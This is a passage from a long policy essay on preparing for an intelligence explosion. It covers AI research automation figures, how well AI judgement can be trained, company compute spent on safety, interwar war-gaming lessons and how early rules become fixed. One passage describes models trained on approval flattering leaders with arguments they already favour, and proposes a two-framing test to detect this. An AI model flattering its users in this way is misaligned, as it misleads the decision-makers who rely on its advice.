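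Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit from seeming to be ahead. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes, which may be the hardest ones. Anthropic relied on Slack messages and other work records. That may be better than asking employees, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind rarely give well-calibrated answers. But someone still had to decide from the records what counted as leading.

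The small share of planning in OpenAI's figures doesn't prove that AI plans badly. A good plan can be short, and researchers may keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust anyone else with it. Anthropic found a similar division of labour among users of its coding tool, who made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it.

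### Whether judgement will catch up

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly a gap in ability can close. If planning and judgement improved at that speed, the early period could end within a couple of years.

Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up the work as a whole. Suppose people spend a fifth of their time on a strategy project choosing the question and judging the results, and AI does the rest instantly. The same number of people could complete only five times as many projects. To get the hundredfold increase that ends the early period, the human part would have to shrink to 1% of the project's original time. Something like this has already happened in programming. The Decoder reported in 2026 that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers'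 time.

AI's judgement may improve more slowly. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and now at METR, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that AI learns best where people can recognise success quickly. A developer can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, but finding out whether a policy works might take years. If people instead approve policy papers that look sensible, they train the model to write papers that look sensible. Cotra therefore expects AI to be weaker the further a task is from software and machine learning, and named moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design among the likely weak spots.

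Mathematics is on the favourable side of this divide, because a computer can check a formal proof. By 2025, AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes programs and keeps those that score well, had improved on earlier results for some mathematical problems. Forecasting is in between. A model can learn from thousands of forecasts that can be checked within months, such as those about the next election, but nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050. Moral philosophy is on the unfavourable side because, as Dickens argued, it is difficult to train AI on work that nobody can grade.

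This doesn't mean that AI will be bad at strategy. Some parts of strategy can be checked, such as whether an argument contradicts itself or whether a treaty leaves a loophole. Researchers could also copy Kirgis and colleagues' method. For example, someone who has nearly finished a report on how AI weakens checks and balances could give the report's question to an AI system before publishing, then grade its answer. Repeating this every six months would provide much better evidence than anyone has now about when to hand the work over to AI.

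Cotra also described an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes superb at improving AI but is useless for everything else. People would then know that an intelligence explosion had begun but get no help with its consequences. But companies could use that AI to develop a model that was better at other things, such as moral philosophy or biological defence, if they chose to devote computing power to it.

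### Work that would bring help forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up particular uses of AI. Companies will soon build anything obviously profitable, so outsiders might bring those products forward by only a few weeks. They might gain many months, or even years, on tools that few customers would pay for or that people find hard to imagine, such as software that helps with moral reasoning.

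A few months could matter a lot. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, three months would bring roughly two and a half years of normal progress. A tool for detecting new pathogens might prevent an epidemic if it arrives a month before AI that can design them, but it would be badly late if it arrives three months after.

Collecting better data is one way to speed up the development of such tools. Published papers usually leave out the dead ends, so Forethought suggests also saving working notes and conversations. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test were poor at abandoning a failed approach. Agents might learn to do this from notes that record when and why experienced researchers changed their minds. Forethought also suggests collecting examples of mistakes to help build AI that can warn decision-makers before they make similar ones.

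People can also create tests of performance, which give developers a target and sometimes let a model train itself. To test a tool that checks arguments, researchers could collect a few hundred arguments, half of them with a known flaw, and count how many flaws the tool finds and how many sound arguments it wrongly rejects. They could test a forecasting tool by asking it about events that happened after its training ended. Forethought thinks that if the main obstacle is a shortage of good data, a prize for better tests might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

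Better questions would help too. Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, but that experts were only modestly more successful than intermediate users. Somebody who had studied space law for a year might therefore get most of the benefit, which is encouraging for fields with few experts. Early research can also be useful even if its conclusions are wrong, because a researcher who has learned which questions are badly posed can later give AI better ones.

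Developers can also improve a model by building software around it that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow. The next model may make this software obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if it helps at a critical time.

Governments may not use capable AI even when it is available. If a ministry takes two years to approve a new system and forbids officials to show it confidential documents, its AI help will arrive two years late and without access to the most important papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to change such rules, and a government could begin now with systems that are only moderately useful. Officials could ask an AI adviser about real decisions before making them, record its advice and check a year later whether following it would have helped. By the time better advisers arrived, the ministry would know how to question them and which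 subjects to trust them on.

Flattery is a risk because people tend to approve of advice that agrees with them, and developers often use people's approval to train models. A prime minister who already wants to build an army of drones may then get an eloquent argument for building one. Some companies publish a specification describing how their models should behave, and they can use it to require the same assessment whatever the user seems to want. Outsiders can test whether this works by asking a model the same question about a plan twice, once as somebody who favours it and once as somebody who opposes it, and checking whether the advice changes. Governments could refuse to buy any model that fails this test.

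This probably has to happen before leaders rely on AI, since a leader used to flattery may not want a more honest adviser. But a specification can't force anyone to use a model that follows it, and a leader who dislikes the model's advice can switch to another.

Much of this work provides the feedback that Dickens finds lacking in research on post-explosion problems. If a forecasting tool doesn't improve, its makers can see that within months and try something else. Small groups can also do this work without an international agreement, which they would usually need to delay a dangerous technology. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on speeding up useful applications, and that more than half might do so later. It seems too early to be confident in the higher figure, because the first team working on a tool for moral reasoning might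 bring it forward by a year, but the tenth would probably add very little.

Some of the tools would be dangerous as well as useful. A system that lets governments make unbreakable promises could secure a treaty, but it could also make threats credible, so rivals might race to threaten each other first. Tools that check arguments or detect pathogens carry less of this risk and seem a better place to start.

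### Whether companies will put AI to work on these problems

Even excellent AI advisers won't help with digital minds or space law if their owners use them for other work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that leading AI companies plan to use AI to make later AI safe. She thought this could work, and wanted to extend it to biological defence, better public reasoning and negotiation. If it failed, she thought the most likely reason would be that companies never moved enough AI labour away from making AI more capable, since any company that did so alone might fall behind.

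She gave the example of a company whose AI does the work of 100,000 very able people, of whom only 100 work on safety. That might still be more than the number of humans who worked on safety before. Likewise, a small field such as the study of digital minds could grow even if companies neglected it. But if 20 people work on a question today, adding 100 AI researchers increases the total sixfold, which is not enough to make the earlier work of those 20 insignificant.

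The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Both shares are far above the one in a thousand in Cotra's example, although computing power is not the same as labour. But safety research is mostly about controlling AI and making it reliable, so these figures don't show how much work goes into other problems, such as who should own the Moon.

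Cotra would like every company to publish such figures regularly and raise the share gradually, because a large organisation will find it hard to change direction suddenly during an intelligence explosion. She was sceptical about a law requiring companies to spend half their computing power on safety, since inspectors would need great technical skill to judge what counted as safety work. A contract between the companies to do the same might break competition law.

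Limiting dangerous work doesn't automatically free AI for other problems either. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable class of models, and its reinforcement-learning research cut the computing power it used on Astra by 59% in a week. Work on OpenAI's other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that discussions about slowing AI should also cover how best to use computing power that new controls leave idle. A government that wanted some of it for research on problems after an intelligence explosion would therefore have to ask for it, ideally with research questions ready.

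Foundations could pay for AI labour themselves. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go on AI instead. She thought the best plan might be to hold billions of dollars until an explosion begins and then spend them very quickly. But a foundation would find it hard to spend that fast. At Open Philanthropy, a grant proposal might pass through two to four layers of staff before approval, and Cotra expected at most about a year between AI taking over AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence if nobody slowed things down. Donors would also fear spending everything on a false alarm. A foundation could reduce the delay by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify spending the money and by regularly testing how much of its grantees' work AI can do.

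She would not leave everything until then, and suggested that people specialise now in the work AI will find hardest later, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

### Who will have the best advisers

Outsiders may not be able to use the best AI when they most need it. Cotra described two ways this could happen. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best system to itself and sell a weaker one. Or it might sell its best system only at an enormous price, because it could instead use the computing power to build the next model.

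Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at the start of an intelligence explosion, so that competition would force them to sell good models. The leader's advantage could then grow even if the gap in time stayed the same. If two companies follow the same path, with the leader one step ahead, and growth speeds up from 2% to 4% to 8% per step, the leader's advantage rises from 2% to 4% to 8%. With steady growth, it would stay the same.

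High prices are the easier problem to prepare for. A foundation could buy chips, rent them out until an intelligence explosion begins and then take them back, although it would still need a company's permission to run the best models on them. It could also hold shares in chip makers, which would probably rise in value with the price of computing power.

Security is a newer reason to limit access. OpenAI restricted Astra because early evidence suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking, and even OpenAI's own researchers could use it only in more secure environments. The model that gives the best advice on a treaty may well also be able to attack a power grid. If companies keep such models from all outsiders, university researchers and small governments will have to work with weaker ones. Companies could reduce the harm to these groups by offering a version that refuses to help with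 hacking, or by letting approved researchers use the full model at a secure site.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of employees. These evaluators will examine the company rather than work on space law, but a similar arrangement could let a parliament's research staff use the best models. That arrangement would be far easier to negotiate now than when one company is well ahead and no longer needs customers.

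For some questions, it matters little who has access to AI help, as long as somebody does the work and publishes it. If one company's AI produced a good theory of how to treat digital minds, everybody could read it. But governments need their own access when they have to decide quickly, use secret information or deal with somebody whose interests differ from theirs. For example, a legislature considering whether to restrict an AI company shouldn't have to depend on that company's model for advice.

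## How interwar military planning fared in the Second World War

Anyone who prepares for an intelligence explosion without good AI advisers has to plan for conditions that nobody has experienced. Armed forces did something similar between 1919 and 1939, and the Second World War then tested their plans. Officers knew that aircraft, tanks and submarines would change the next war, but they couldn't fight one to find out how. Most of what they knew about these weapons came from early models used in the First World War.

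The record of interwar planners is a closer match for work on post-explosion problems than most old forecasts are, because the planners had to both predict and decide what to build, whom to train and what to do first. They usually had little money and faced opposition from colleagues who thought the new weapons were overrated.

### The rush to Manila

American planners gave each possible enemy a colour, and Japan was orange. Until the mid-1930s, War Plan Orange called for the US fleet to leave Hawaii as soon as war broke out and sail more than 8,000 kilometres to the Philippines, then an American possession, before the Japanese could conquer them. This dash across the Pacific was known as the "through ticket to Manila". From there the fleet would fight one great battle against Japan's battleships and then blockade the country.

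The route ran through the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which Japan governed, so Japanese submarines and aircraft could wear the fleet down on the way. Early losses mattered a great deal, because planners thought that strength in a battleship action rose with the square of the number of ships. Under the naval treaty of 1930 the United States could keep 15 battleships and Japan nine. The American advantage would therefore depend on how many arrived fit to fight:

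- all 15: 15² ÷ 9² = 225 ÷ 81 ≈ 2.8 to 1
- 12: 12² ÷ 9² = 144 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.8 to 1
- nine: 9² ÷ 9² = 1 to 1

The navy explored this problem through war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Student officers commanded the two fleets under detailed rules about speed, gunfire and damage, and began by working out how the situation looked to the Japanese. Each year ended with a month-long "big game", usually based on the current plan against Japan. In *Winning a Future War* (2018), the naval analyst Norman Friedman argues that these games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning the navy into the fleet that won the war.

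In the big war game of 1933, the American fleet fought its way to a harbour in the southern Philippines and was still stronger than the Japanese fleet. But torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships, which had to keep pumping to stay afloat, and the harbour had no dry dock. Van Auken, an officer who analysed the game, pointed out that the ships would settle on the bottom as soon as the pumps stopped. Japan's damaged battleships could reach their own shipyards, so Japan would end up as well placed as if it had won the battle.

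The college's president sent this analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's most senior officer. Friedman found no other game report in the planning files that had gone so high. In 1935 a new joint plan dropped the relief of the Philippines. Instead, the fleet would advance by stages, capturing islands and building bases on them. The Marine Corps adopted landing on defended shores as its main future task, the navy began to practise such landings, and every later big game included seizing an island.

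American forces landed in the Gilbert Islands in November 1943, in the Marshalls early in 1944 and in the Marianas that summer. By then carriers had replaced battleships as the core of the fleet, and General MacArthur was leading a second advance from the south-west that the old plan had not included. Even so, the planners had settled on the broad strategy about eight years in advance.

It is less certain that the 1933 game changed their minds. Stanley Embick, the army general who commanded the forts in Manila Bay, called the rush an act of madness that same year. Friedman wrote his book under contract to the navy's own history office. Little correspondence between the college and the planners survives, so he connects the game with the new plan partly because one followed the other. Probably many officers already had doubts, and the game gave them a worked example that was hard to dismiss.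 That would still have been a real contribution, because giving up the Philippines and their garrison was politically painful, and general unease might not have been enough to change the plan.

### Fighting with aircraft that did not exist

The games had a clearer effect on how the navy used aircraft. In early 1924, students gamed a battle over a convoy that Blue, the American side, was taking from Guam to the Philippines. Each side had a large carrier, although the real navy had only the small experimental *Langley* and its first two large carriers would not enter service until late 1927.

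Orange attacked the Blue carrier three times without hitting it. Blue found the Orange carrier on the second day and dropped 66 bombs, eight of which hit and wrecked its flight deck. Under the rules, only a shipyard could repair such damage, so Orange had lost control of the air. But Blue also lost 17 fighters in a single fight because they ran out of fuel while waiting to land. Under the 1923 rules, a carrier could recover one aircraft every two minutes, so landing all 41 fighters that Blue had in the air during that attack would have taken 82 minutes.

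The officer commanding Blue's aircraft was almost certainly Captain Joseph Reeves, who went on to run the college's tactics department and later found a way to operate more aircraft from each carrier. Friedman thinks this was decisive at Midway in June 1942, where three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones. Other games showed how easily a few small bombs could put a carrier out of action, and the navy responded with light wooden flight decks that a crew could repair at sea. Players also lost aircraft very quickly, and before the war the navy set up programmes to train enough replacement pilots, which Japan did not do.

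The navy also tested its ideas at sea. In *To Train the Fleet for War*, Nofi (2010) describes each of the 21 "fleet problems", large mock battles held between 1923 and 1940. One real ship might stand for several imaginary ones, and a single aircraft for a squadron. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Nofi, officers argued fiercely over how often bombs and torpedoes should count as hits, and sometimes bent or broke the rules to win. Walker Mills, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that each side could act freely and that the planners often gave the American side so few ships that it was likely to lose. Umpires judged the results, and officers then critiqued them. The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) describes the exercises as a test bed for the navy's doctrine and tactics.

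In January 1929 Reeves, by then an admiral, used the carrier *Saratoga* in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. He came within 140 miles and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. They arrived unopposed, and the umpires ruled that two locks were destroyed and the canal was unusable. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* also records that a cruiser cheated by continuing to send information to its former commander after changing sides during the exercise.

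In February 1932 Admiral Harry Yarnell carried out a successful mock air raid on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor is located, but the umpires concluded that in a real attack on the well-defended island the carriers would probably suffer heavy losses. Japanese observers took the raid more seriously, according to American Heritage's *Early Warning*, and in 1936 Japan's naval staff college recommended opening a war with a surprise attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

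Games and exercises were useful partly because each could correct the other. The games let officers try out large carriers years before any existed, but the results depended on guesses about how well aircraft would perform. Exercises gave the college better figures. For example, it lowered the estimated chance of hitting a moving ship as pilots learned how hard this was. Friedman thinks that experienced officers' judgment was usually more reliable than the games for familiar ships and weapons, but that the games were more reliable for new weapons, about which experience could mislead. Many officers in the fleet found the games artificial and thought they favoured impractical technology.

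### What the games missed

In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told students at the college that its officers had rehearsed the war with Japan in games so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", except the kamikaze pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships. People who recommend war games like to quote him, but he was speaking at the college's invitation 15 years after winning, and he left out other surprises.

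American submarines sank more than half the merchant tonnage Japan lost. No interwar game included a submarine campaign against Japanese trade on anything like that scale. Friedman's best explanation is that planners expected powerful neutrals, above all the British Empire, to limit how the United States could fight. They did not imagine that a war in Europe would leave the colonies of the Far East almost defenceless.

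Those submarines also went to war with faulty torpedoes. The standard model ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger often fired too early or not at all, and its contact trigger tended to jam on a direct hit. The navy had designed the torpedo in Newport, near the college, but had hardly ever fired one with a live warhead, to save money. It did not fix all three faults until the autumn of 1943.

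A better war game would not have found these faults, because players can only use the weapon performance written into the rules. The college's rules already allowed for unreliable weapons by assuming that half of all torpedoes dropped from aircraft would fail to run properly. Finding the faults required firing real torpedoes at a real target, and a few dozen shots would probably have been enough.

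StrategyPage mentions another gap, in protecting convoys and hunting submarines. In the first half of 1942 German submarines sank several hundred merchant ships off the American coast and in the Caribbean. Even an accurate forecast didn't always help. Students playing the Japanese had often chosen risky night attacks with torpedoes, but in August 1942 Japanese cruisers still surprised an Allied force at night near Savo Island and sank four heavy cruisers.

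Players also made mistakes about politics. They never considered that Japan might refuse to come to terms after its defeat was clear, or that an enraged American public would keep fighting while shipyards built a new fleet. Sometimes they identified a problem but not its solution. In a game about a trade war with Britain, the American side lost cruisers much faster than it could replace them. Van Auken concluded that the United States would need an ally with many cruisers to fight Japan for long, and that only Britain could be that ally. When the war came, Britain had none to spare. The United States had enough ships largely because the fall of France had frightened Congress into paying for a huge building programme in 1940.

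An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the US Naval War College's part in the victory as partly a myth. Navy leaders often ignored the college's war games, and the essay argues that the games mainly influenced the officers who played them. In 1934 the navy moved the college out of the office of the Chief of Naval Operations and into its school system, a year after the college's most important game. The shipbuilding plans of 1939 and 1940 again favoured battleships over carriers.

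### Two halves of British air planning

In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". British officials tried to estimate how many people would die in such raids by multiplying the tonnage of bombs they expected by the casualties each ton would cause. They used a figure of 50 casualties per ton, about a third of them deaths, based mainly on a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Over the whole of the First World War, German air raids on Britain had caused about 16 casualties per ton.

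By 1937 they expected a 60-day attack to kill 600,000 people:

- 600 tons a day × 60 days = 36,000 tons
- 36,000 tons × 50 = 1.8 million casualties
- 1.8 million ÷ 3 = 600,000 deaths

German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. A group of psychiatrists had also predicted three to four million cases of panic and other mental illness in the first six months, but that epidemic never came. The casualty forecast looked precise, but it depended on a number taken from a handful of unusually deadly raids, and nobody could check it until the bombing began.

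The Royal Air Force hoped to win a war by bombing Germany, but never seriously tested whether it could. In the two years before the war, hundreds of its bombers made forced landings in Britain because their crews had got lost. This was strong evidence that crews would struggle to find a factory in Germany at night, but the air force's leaders did not change their theory.

They had expected bombers in tight formation to defend themselves by day. In December 1939, German fighters shot down 12 of 22 Wellington bombers near Wilhelmshaven, and Bomber Command soon turned to attacking mainly at night. For more than a year its crews reported hitting their targets. In August 1941 a civil servant named D. M. Butt compared these reports with over 600 photographs taken from the bombers during June and July. The Butt Report counted a crew as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle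 of nearly 80 square miles. Among crews who said they had attacked the target, the results were:

| Target or conditions | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Bomber Command received feedback every morning, but it came from tired crews who had dropped their bombs in the dark and believed they had hit their targets. Feedback during an intelligence explosion may also come quickly without showing what is working. A government could receive daily reports that its safeguards against AI-assisted coups are effective, written by people or AI systems that have no way of knowing whether they are.

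British air defence went much better. In February 1935 scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, the idea behind radar. From the summer of 1936, before a chain of radar stations existed, the air force practised using radar information at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. Bombers acted as raiders. Controllers on the ground received the kind of position reports that radar would later provide, and learned to direct fighters by radio to meet the bombers.

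Pilots and scientists at Biggin Hill discovered that detecting aircraft was only part of the problem. Someone also had to combine conflicting reports, tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones and get orders to the pilots within minutes. The air force built control rooms and telephone networks for this and kept rehearsing. Even so, three days after Britain declared war, a false alarm led British fighters to shoot down two of their own aircraft, killing a pilot. But by the summer of 1940, controllers could send fighters where they were needed instead of wearing them out on patrol, and Germany never won control of the air over Britain.

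Even a well-rehearsed defence could rest on a wrong assumption. British fighter pilots had practised attacking in tight, rigid formations because they expected bombers to come from Germany, which was too far away for fighters to escort them. After France fell, German fighters could reach southern England from French airfields, and they shot down many British pilots who were watching their neighbours' wingtips to stay in formation. Squadrons that survived long enough changed their tactics.

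Officers at the US Army's air school in Alabama repeated the mistake about bombers in a more scientific form. They reasoned that an industrial economy depends on a few key products, and that bombers flying in daylight without fighter escorts could destroy the factories that made them. This theory was hard to test in peacetime, when the newest bombers were about as fast as the fighters they flew against. Ball bearings were one of these key products, and much of German production was in the town of Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 376 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory in Regensburg, and 60 did not return. On 14 October, 291 set out for Schweinfurt and another 60 were lost.

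The October loss rate was about 21%, and a crew had to complete 25 missions before going home. At that rate, a crew's chance of finishing would have been 0.79²⁵, or about one in 360. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany until early 1944, when they had enough long-range fighters. They could have designed such fighters sooner but gave them little priority, partly because their theory implied that bombers didn't need escorts.

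### French and German officers study the same war

French and German officers had fought each other for four years, so they had much the same evidence about modern war. The French concluded that firepower dominated the battlefield and that an attack would fail unless artillery prepared it carefully. They developed the "methodical battle", in which infantry and tanks advanced a limited distance, waited for the guns to catch up and advanced again. Senior commanders controlled the timing. This was a reasonable approach because attacks of roughly this kind had succeeded in 1918, and a tightly controlled plan suited conscripts who, from 1928, served for only one year.

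Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army after its defeat, began by asking what it had misunderstood. In December 1919 he set up dozens of committees, in which several hundred officers eventually took part. He asked them four things:

- which situations had arisen in the war that nobody had considered beforehand
- how well pre-war ideas had dealt with them
- what rules had emerged for using the new weapons
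- which of the new problems still had no solution

Somebody preparing for an intelligence explosion could ask nearly the same questions about the arrival of chatbots or the 2020 pandemic. The last question is especially useful because reviews of past crises tend to describe the problems that people solved.

The committees' work led to a doctrine in which junior officers looked for weak points and exploited them without waiting for orders. The peace treaty banned Germany from having tanks, so soldiers trained with cars covered in wood and canvas to look like them. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how, under Seeckt, leaders at all levels used war games to study existing plans, the ground they might fight on and how an enemy would react to a German offensive. After Germany conquered Poland in 1939, the army collected reports on what its units had done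 badly and spent the winter retraining.

French officers had less freedom to disagree. In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, required them to get approval before publishing or lecturing on military subjects. The effects were visible at Sedan, where German infantry crossed the River Meuse on the afternoon of 13 May 1940. French commanders ordered a counter-attack with tanks that evening, but it did not begin until the next morning, after German tanks had also crossed the river.

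The contrast between French and German planning is real, but the speed of the French defeat makes it look larger than it was. Germany first planned to make its main attack through central Belgium, where the French were sending their best troops. It changed the plan early in 1940, partly because a staff officer carrying the old one had crash-landed in Belgium that January. If Germany had kept the original plan, the French doctrine of methodical battle might have worked well enough, and military historians might now praise it as a sensible lesson from the First World War. The German army was also much worse at supply and intelligence than at tactics. In late 1940, staff officers ran war games for the invasion of the Soviet Union that showed how thinly the troops would be spread, but the army invaded anyway.

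### What the better planners had in common

Testing an idea against someone trying to defeat it seems to have helped most. The rush to Manila looked feasible until students playing the Japanese began firing torpedoes. British controllers had to intercept real aircraft flying towards them. Bombing enthusiasts, by contrast, mostly relied on a chain of plausible claims about how people and factories would respond to attack, and no one played the German fighter pilots or the Londoners who would refuse to give in.

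But games are easy to misuse. Japan's navy also played them, and CIMSEC notes that the games led the navy to change parts of the Pearl Harbor attack but not to re-examine a critical part of its plan for Midway. Two Japanese officers later described how this happened. During a game in the spring of 1942, an umpire ruled that American aircraft had hit the Japanese carriers nine times and sunk two. The admiral in charge reduced the hits to three and the losses to one, and the sunken carrier then reappeared in the next phase. A few weeks later, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers at Midway.

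Permission to report failure therefore matters as much as the exercise, and it needs to come from someone who can act on the report. Van Auken could write that the fleet's main war plan would lose the war, and his superior passed that judgment on. The umpires who discounted Yarnell's raid had no obvious reason to please anyone, but they judged an unfamiliar weapon by their experience with familiar ones. In a government's exercise on AI, officials might likewise soften the result, or honestly but mistakenly rule that an AI system couldn't have done what the other team claimed.

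Planning against a specific opponent also helped. The US Navy expected to fight Japan in the Pacific, so its planners could study the same islands year after year and see which part of the plan had failed when they revised it. But France had an even more obvious opponent and knew roughly where it would attack, and Britain's bomber force had a specific opponent too. Knowing the enemy gives planners something definite to test, but it doesn't ensure that they test it.

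These comparisons can't show how much each condition contributed. Even with only these three conditions, each present or absent, there are eight possible combinations and only about half a dozen famous cases. The cases also differ in size, money, geography and luck. The United States had such an industrial advantage that it would probably have beaten Japan with a worse plan, though more slowly and with more lives lost. Japan would have had too few shipyards even if its officers had foreseen everything.

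Historians also know who won before they choose what to study. An officer who predicted the importance of carriers is more likely to get a biography than one who thought just as carefully about airships. Players in the Newport games did try airships as long-range scouts, some carrying fighters. If airships had worked, people might cite those games as another example of successful foresight. A fairer test would list every major conclusion the college reached between 1919 and 1939 and score each one. Friedman examined all the surviving games of the senior course, which is much better than picking the famous one, but he was explaining a success and did not score the college's conclusions.

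### How far an intelligence explosion is comparable

Like interwar military planners, people preparing for an intelligence explosion know that a technology is coming, but have seen only primitive versions of it and can't test its full effects. The interwar record suggests that they can still learn something by imitating the technology before it exists. A government could imitate advanced AI in exercises, as the Royal Air Force did with radar at Biggin Hill. In an exercise about a coup, one person could play a president whose civil service obeys every order at once, while others played judges, generals and state governors. A team of specialists could play the president's AI adviser. If twenty groups played the same game, the organisers would see which safeguards failed most often. They could then weaken the imaginary AI to find out when each safeguard began to work again.

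The next step would be to keep the rules up to date. The navy learned from real flights how often pilots could hit a moving ship. Researchers could likewise measure how often current AI systems refuse an unlawful order and put the result into next year's exercise. They should also look for the equivalent of the torpedo, a component that everyone assumes will work but somebody could test cheaply. A switch meant to shut down a data centre would be a good candidate.

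The comparison is weaker on who will be involved. Japan was the navy's most likely enemy throughout the interwar years. In an intelligence explosion, the danger might come from a rival country, an elected leader, a company or an AI system, and the same people could be allies on one problem and opponents on another. Coups by a head of government are perhaps the closest match to Plan Orange, because the offices, the law and the chain of command are already known. Planners working on how to divide other star systems have no known opponent, no map and no exercises that could supply realistic rules.

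Military planners also agreed on what counted as success, and an umpire could rule that a lock was out of action. No umpire can settle whether a digital mind has moral rights. People could still run an exercise on the politics of the question, with teams playing, for example, a company, a court and a campaign for AI welfare. They might discover that a proposed protection is easy to evade, but they would not learn whether it protects the right things.

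No officer in 1925 expected that something would soon be able to plan a war far better than people could. Newport's students had no reason to leave the Pacific to a later adviser, so the value of their work didn't depend on when one would arrive. Their success is evidence that people can sometimes prepare well for unfamiliar conditions, but it isn't evidence against leaving work to better advisers, because the navy never had that choice. Someone who expects excellent AI advisers by 2031 can admire the 1933 game and still think that a question that needs an answer by 2040 should wait for them.

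Speed may be the most worrying difference. The navy took about 21 months of war to repair its torpedoes, and the Royal Air Force took nearly two years to learn how badly its bombers were missing. Both still ended on the winning side because the war lasted long enough for them to correct their mistakes. If technology were advancing ten times faster than usual, 21 months would bring more than 17 years of normal progress. A country that took that long to fix a fault in its safeguards might find that they were designed for a kind of AI that nobody used any more.

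## Do early ideas become fixed before they are sound?

The US Navy could repair its torpedoes once its officers accepted that the torpedoes were faulty. A faulty treaty is harder to repair, because the people who notice the fault may be unable to change the text, and the people who can change it may benefit from leaving it as it is. Drafting rules for digital minds or other star systems today could therefore do harm if the rules are flawed and get adopted.

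An early idea does lasting harm only if it is poor, people adopt it in place of a better one they would otherwise have chosen, and correcting it takes long enough to matter. Most early research on post-explosion problems will probably have no influence on law, so the danger comes mainly from the small part that persuades people.

### How an idea becomes fixed

Sometimes the law makes early ideas hard to change. Suppose a treaty has 172 parties, as many as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and each has a 99% chance of accepting a sensible amendment. If one refusal blocks the amendment and the decisions are independent, the chance that it passes is 0.99¹⁷², or about 18%. If three-quarters of the parties can change the treaty for everyone, the amendment is nearly certain to pass.

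A rule can also create a group that defends it. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 a year each and brings ten companies $5 million a year each. It costs people twice as much as the companies gain, but nobody will lobby against it to save $1 a year, while each company can afford several lobbyists to defend it.

Anchoring affects the debate before any law exists. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. The first serious proposal about digital minds will seem much more relevant than a number on a wheel, so it may anchor people more strongly.

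Technical standards persist because people have built equipment to fit them. Most early British railways used a track gauge inherited from colliery wagonways. Trains on Isambard Kingdom Brunel's wider gauge ran faster in trials in 1845, but several times as much track already used the older gauge, and the last of Brunel's lines converted to it in 1892. If AI systems that trade with one another all adopt a protocol that can't record whom each system works for, adding that feature later could be as expensive as converting the railways was.

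### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

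Some invented numbers show what this implies about when to act:

| When governments act | Chance they know the right rule | Chance they can get a rule adopted | Right rule adopted | Wrong rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 90% | 27% | 63% |
| Midway | 60% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Late | 90% | 20% | 18% | 2% |

If a wrong rule does no harm, the best time to act is midway. If a wrong rule does as much harm as the right one does good, acting late is slightly better than acting midway (18 − 2 = 16, against 36 − 24 = 12), and acting early is much worse than never acting. But if people can repeal half of the wrong rules before they do any damage, acting midway is best again (24, against 17 for acting late). So the best time to act depends a good deal on how easily people can undo a mistake.

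Collingridge drew a similar conclusion. His remedies include keeping several technologies available and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, though Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests another approach by dividing control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can build much of this before it knows what to forbid. It could, for example, train inspectors who understand data centres and decide later which rules they will enforce.

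### Rules for mining the deep seabed

The closest precedent for writing property rules for other star systems may be the attempt to write them for the ocean floor. In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting nodules rich in nickel and other metals from the deep Pacific fairly soon. The governments spent years negotiating who would be allowed to collect them, and put the result in Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea convention.

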